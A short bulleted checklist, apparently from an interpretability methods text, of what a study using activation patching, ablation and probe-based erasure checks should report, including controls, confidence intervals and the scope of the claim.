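- Native ceilings for patching and ablation in each condition, using as many donors in each average as the cross-condition tests do.
- Results for every matched control, including an equal value, the same answer from a different computation, the whole activation, and a third task after ablation.
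- An erasure check, with a newly trained probe's accuracy in both conditions and the value that replaced the removed one.
- Confidence intervals for all four measurements and for the difference between directions, with the number of items tested and excluded.
- The scope of the claim: the model, site, inputs and behaviour tested, and any of the four measurements that the researchers did not make.
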